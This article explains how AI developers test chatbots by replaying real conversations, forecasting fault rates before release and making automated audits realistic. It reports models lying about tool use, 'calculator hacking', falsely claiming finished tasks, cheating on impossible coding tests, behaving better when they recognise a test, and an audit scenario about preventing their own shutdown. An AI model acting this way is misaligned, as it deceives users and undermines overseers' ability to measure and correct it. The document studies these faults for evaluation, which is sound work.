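*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured how much reusing an earlier conversation affects test results. Its scenarios build up to a final request that the system should handle with care, such as one about a beginner's spreadsheet project that has grown into software for a whole company. Average pass rates on the same 200 cases were similar across methods: 36.5% in live conversations with a simulated user, 35.0% when all the user's turns were replayed, and 32.5% when only the final reply was new.

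Individual results changed much more. Chen and colleagues took cases that one model had passed live and another had failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's conversation. This turned 45.8% of the failures into passes when only the user's messages were carried over, and 62.5% when the passing model's replies were included too. Giving the passing model the failing model's conversation turned 54.2% of the passes into failures with the user's messages alone, and 60.4% with the replies included. When models received their own earlier conversations, at most 3.6% of the results changed.

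A new chatbot therefore carries over some of the old one's successes and mistakes. Since every candidate carries over the same ones, replaying a single turn probably makes the candidates look more alike than they are. The effect may be smaller in ordinary customer service, because these conversations were with simulated users and the scenarios were designed so that earlier replies could mislead a model.

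How much the rankings change depends on what the developer compares. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants remember facts about a simulated user over a long series of conversations. They scored each assistant on its own conversations and then on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Of ten ways of organising an assistant's memory, the one that scored best on its own conversations came fourth on GPT-4.1's. The order of eight language models without added memory systems changed less, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped two places. Some of the scores were so close that chance could explain part of the reordering.

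Extracting a scenario lets the conversation develop naturally, but it brings back the problems of model-written tests. Chen and colleagues started from public logs and had a model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, write the scenarios. Human reviewers found 87 of 100 scenarios sound on all three criteria. A newer Opus model then came second of the nine models tested, passing 288 of the 490 scenarios, while Kimi K3 came first with 292. The gap is so small that even a slight self-bias could affect the order.

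A shop can combine the methods. Replaying one turn is enough to estimate how often a chatbot is rude or invents a policy. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve such estimates. But a tester cannot tell from a single reply whether Rossi gets his keyboard, so testing whole tasks still requires a simulated user or a person.

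### Forecasts compared with what happened

OpenAI described this approach as "production evaluations" in December 2025 and now calls it deployment simulation. Before a release, the new model answers messages from conversations with its predecessor, and a judge identifies the faulty replies. Researchers use the share of faulty replies to forecast the rate after release. They then apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

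Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, with these results for six of the 20 faults. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
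| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum with its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this fault was too low by a factor of 21.

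The forecasts have to be better than assuming that nothing will change. In the first three rows of the table, the forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was, but in the last three it was further away. Over all 20 faults, the forecast was closer for 11, and Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage in their main statistical test. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates (on a logarithmic scale) over three releases. A high correlation is to be expected, because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates.

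The simulation did better on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases. This comparison favours the simulation because, on these faults, assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor. A developer also cannot know before the release which faults these will be.

Comparing the simulation with the challenging prompts is fairer. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. A random sample of ordinary messages therefore seems to predict changes in the rate of forbidden content in everyday use better than a collection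 of difficult ones.

The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts slightly weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026. They registered a second set in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates. The first set estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The second set had a clearer advantage, though it shrank after the researchers corrected errors in the analysis (p = 0.047).

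To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the conversations were real, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test's set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

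Good forecasts do not show that the judge is right. The same GPT-5 judge scored the simulated and the real replies, so any faults it misses are absent from both rates.

People outside OpenAI can make rougher forecasts from the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six faults most closely related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

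### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. For example, an agent might score too high because during a benchmark it gets explicit approval before every change, but skips that step with customers. A score can also be too low if a model misbehaves in a simulation because its actions have no real consequences.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Researchers often look for signs of this awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reports that such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an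 increase from 20% to 80% over training.

A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. Given one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like from 76% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Models may recognize tests less often when no one asks them to.

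Real messages appear to be much harder to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of conversation, all with GPT-5.2.

| | Real use | Replayed real conversations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

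The contrast is large, but the other tests were easy to spot. They included exam questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception, and GPT-5.2 often relied on clues such as a request for a file called "solution.py". The comparison did not include simulated customers like those in τ-bench, which might be harder to recognise.

GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model normally has to continue its predecessor's. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the old replies explained 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. They recommend using conversations with a model from the same family, as OpenAI does.

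### Making automated audits more realistic

Model-written scenarios are still needed for situations that seldom appear in logs. Anthropic's Petri runs such tests. A model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns, looking for bad behaviour, and Petri then scores the conversation. The auditor normally invents everything, including the instructions and files given to the system under test, and many of these details could reveal that the conversation is a test.

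Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the audit half the time. When the audits asked a coding assistant to pass an impossible test, the judge chose them 4.6% of the time. Letting the auditor use real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8%.

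Real materials helped less when the situation itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the assistant learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. After Kissane and colleagues rewrote this scenario, the judge chose the audit 15.0% of the time. Adding real materials as well raised that to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful WildChat requests for tests, so a realistic test of harmful requests may always look somewhat artificial.

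For chatbots, the user's messages matter more than the code. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real WildChat messages to imitate, but this did not make its messages substantially more realistic. Earlier attempts to make simulated customers more lifelike with better prompts had similar trouble.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two other remedies: a second model that returns implausible messages to the auditor for rewriting, and scenarios revised by hand. Together they reduced signs of test recognition by a median of 47.3% across Claude models. But the revised scenarios also made the opportunity to misbehave harder to spot, and some models apparently missed it. Fewer bad actions in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model missed the opportunity.

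So far, greater realism has not changed the measured behaviour much. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible coding tests about as often when the audits looked more real, and Anthropic found broadly similar rates of most kinds of misbehaviour with and without its remedies. Either recognising an audit had little influence on how these models behaved, or the audits were still too easy to recognise. Anthropic has since announced Dish, an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real instructions and the real software around it.

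Models also rank in much the same order on Petri as in ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.973. Everyday faults may predict behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may mainly reflect everyday faults, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which alone would produce a high correlation.

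### What logs leave out

A log looks much the same whether a customer left satisfied or gave up. The shop can learn more by asking a sample of customers afterwards, or by checking who phoned about the same problem the next day. The shop will still miss people who saw the chat window but didn't use it, and those who refused to let it use their conversations. If people with bad experiences are more likely to refuse, a test built from the remaining conversations will be too easy.

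Customers also adapt to what a chatbot can do. If the old chatbot could not issue refunds, few people will have kept asking for them, so the logs will contain few refund requests for testing a new chatbot that can. Even without new features, requests change with the season. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many faults varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. They suggest using the most recent conversations.

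Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. To find such failures, the shop has to write dangerous conversations itself or have a model write them. Those tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.
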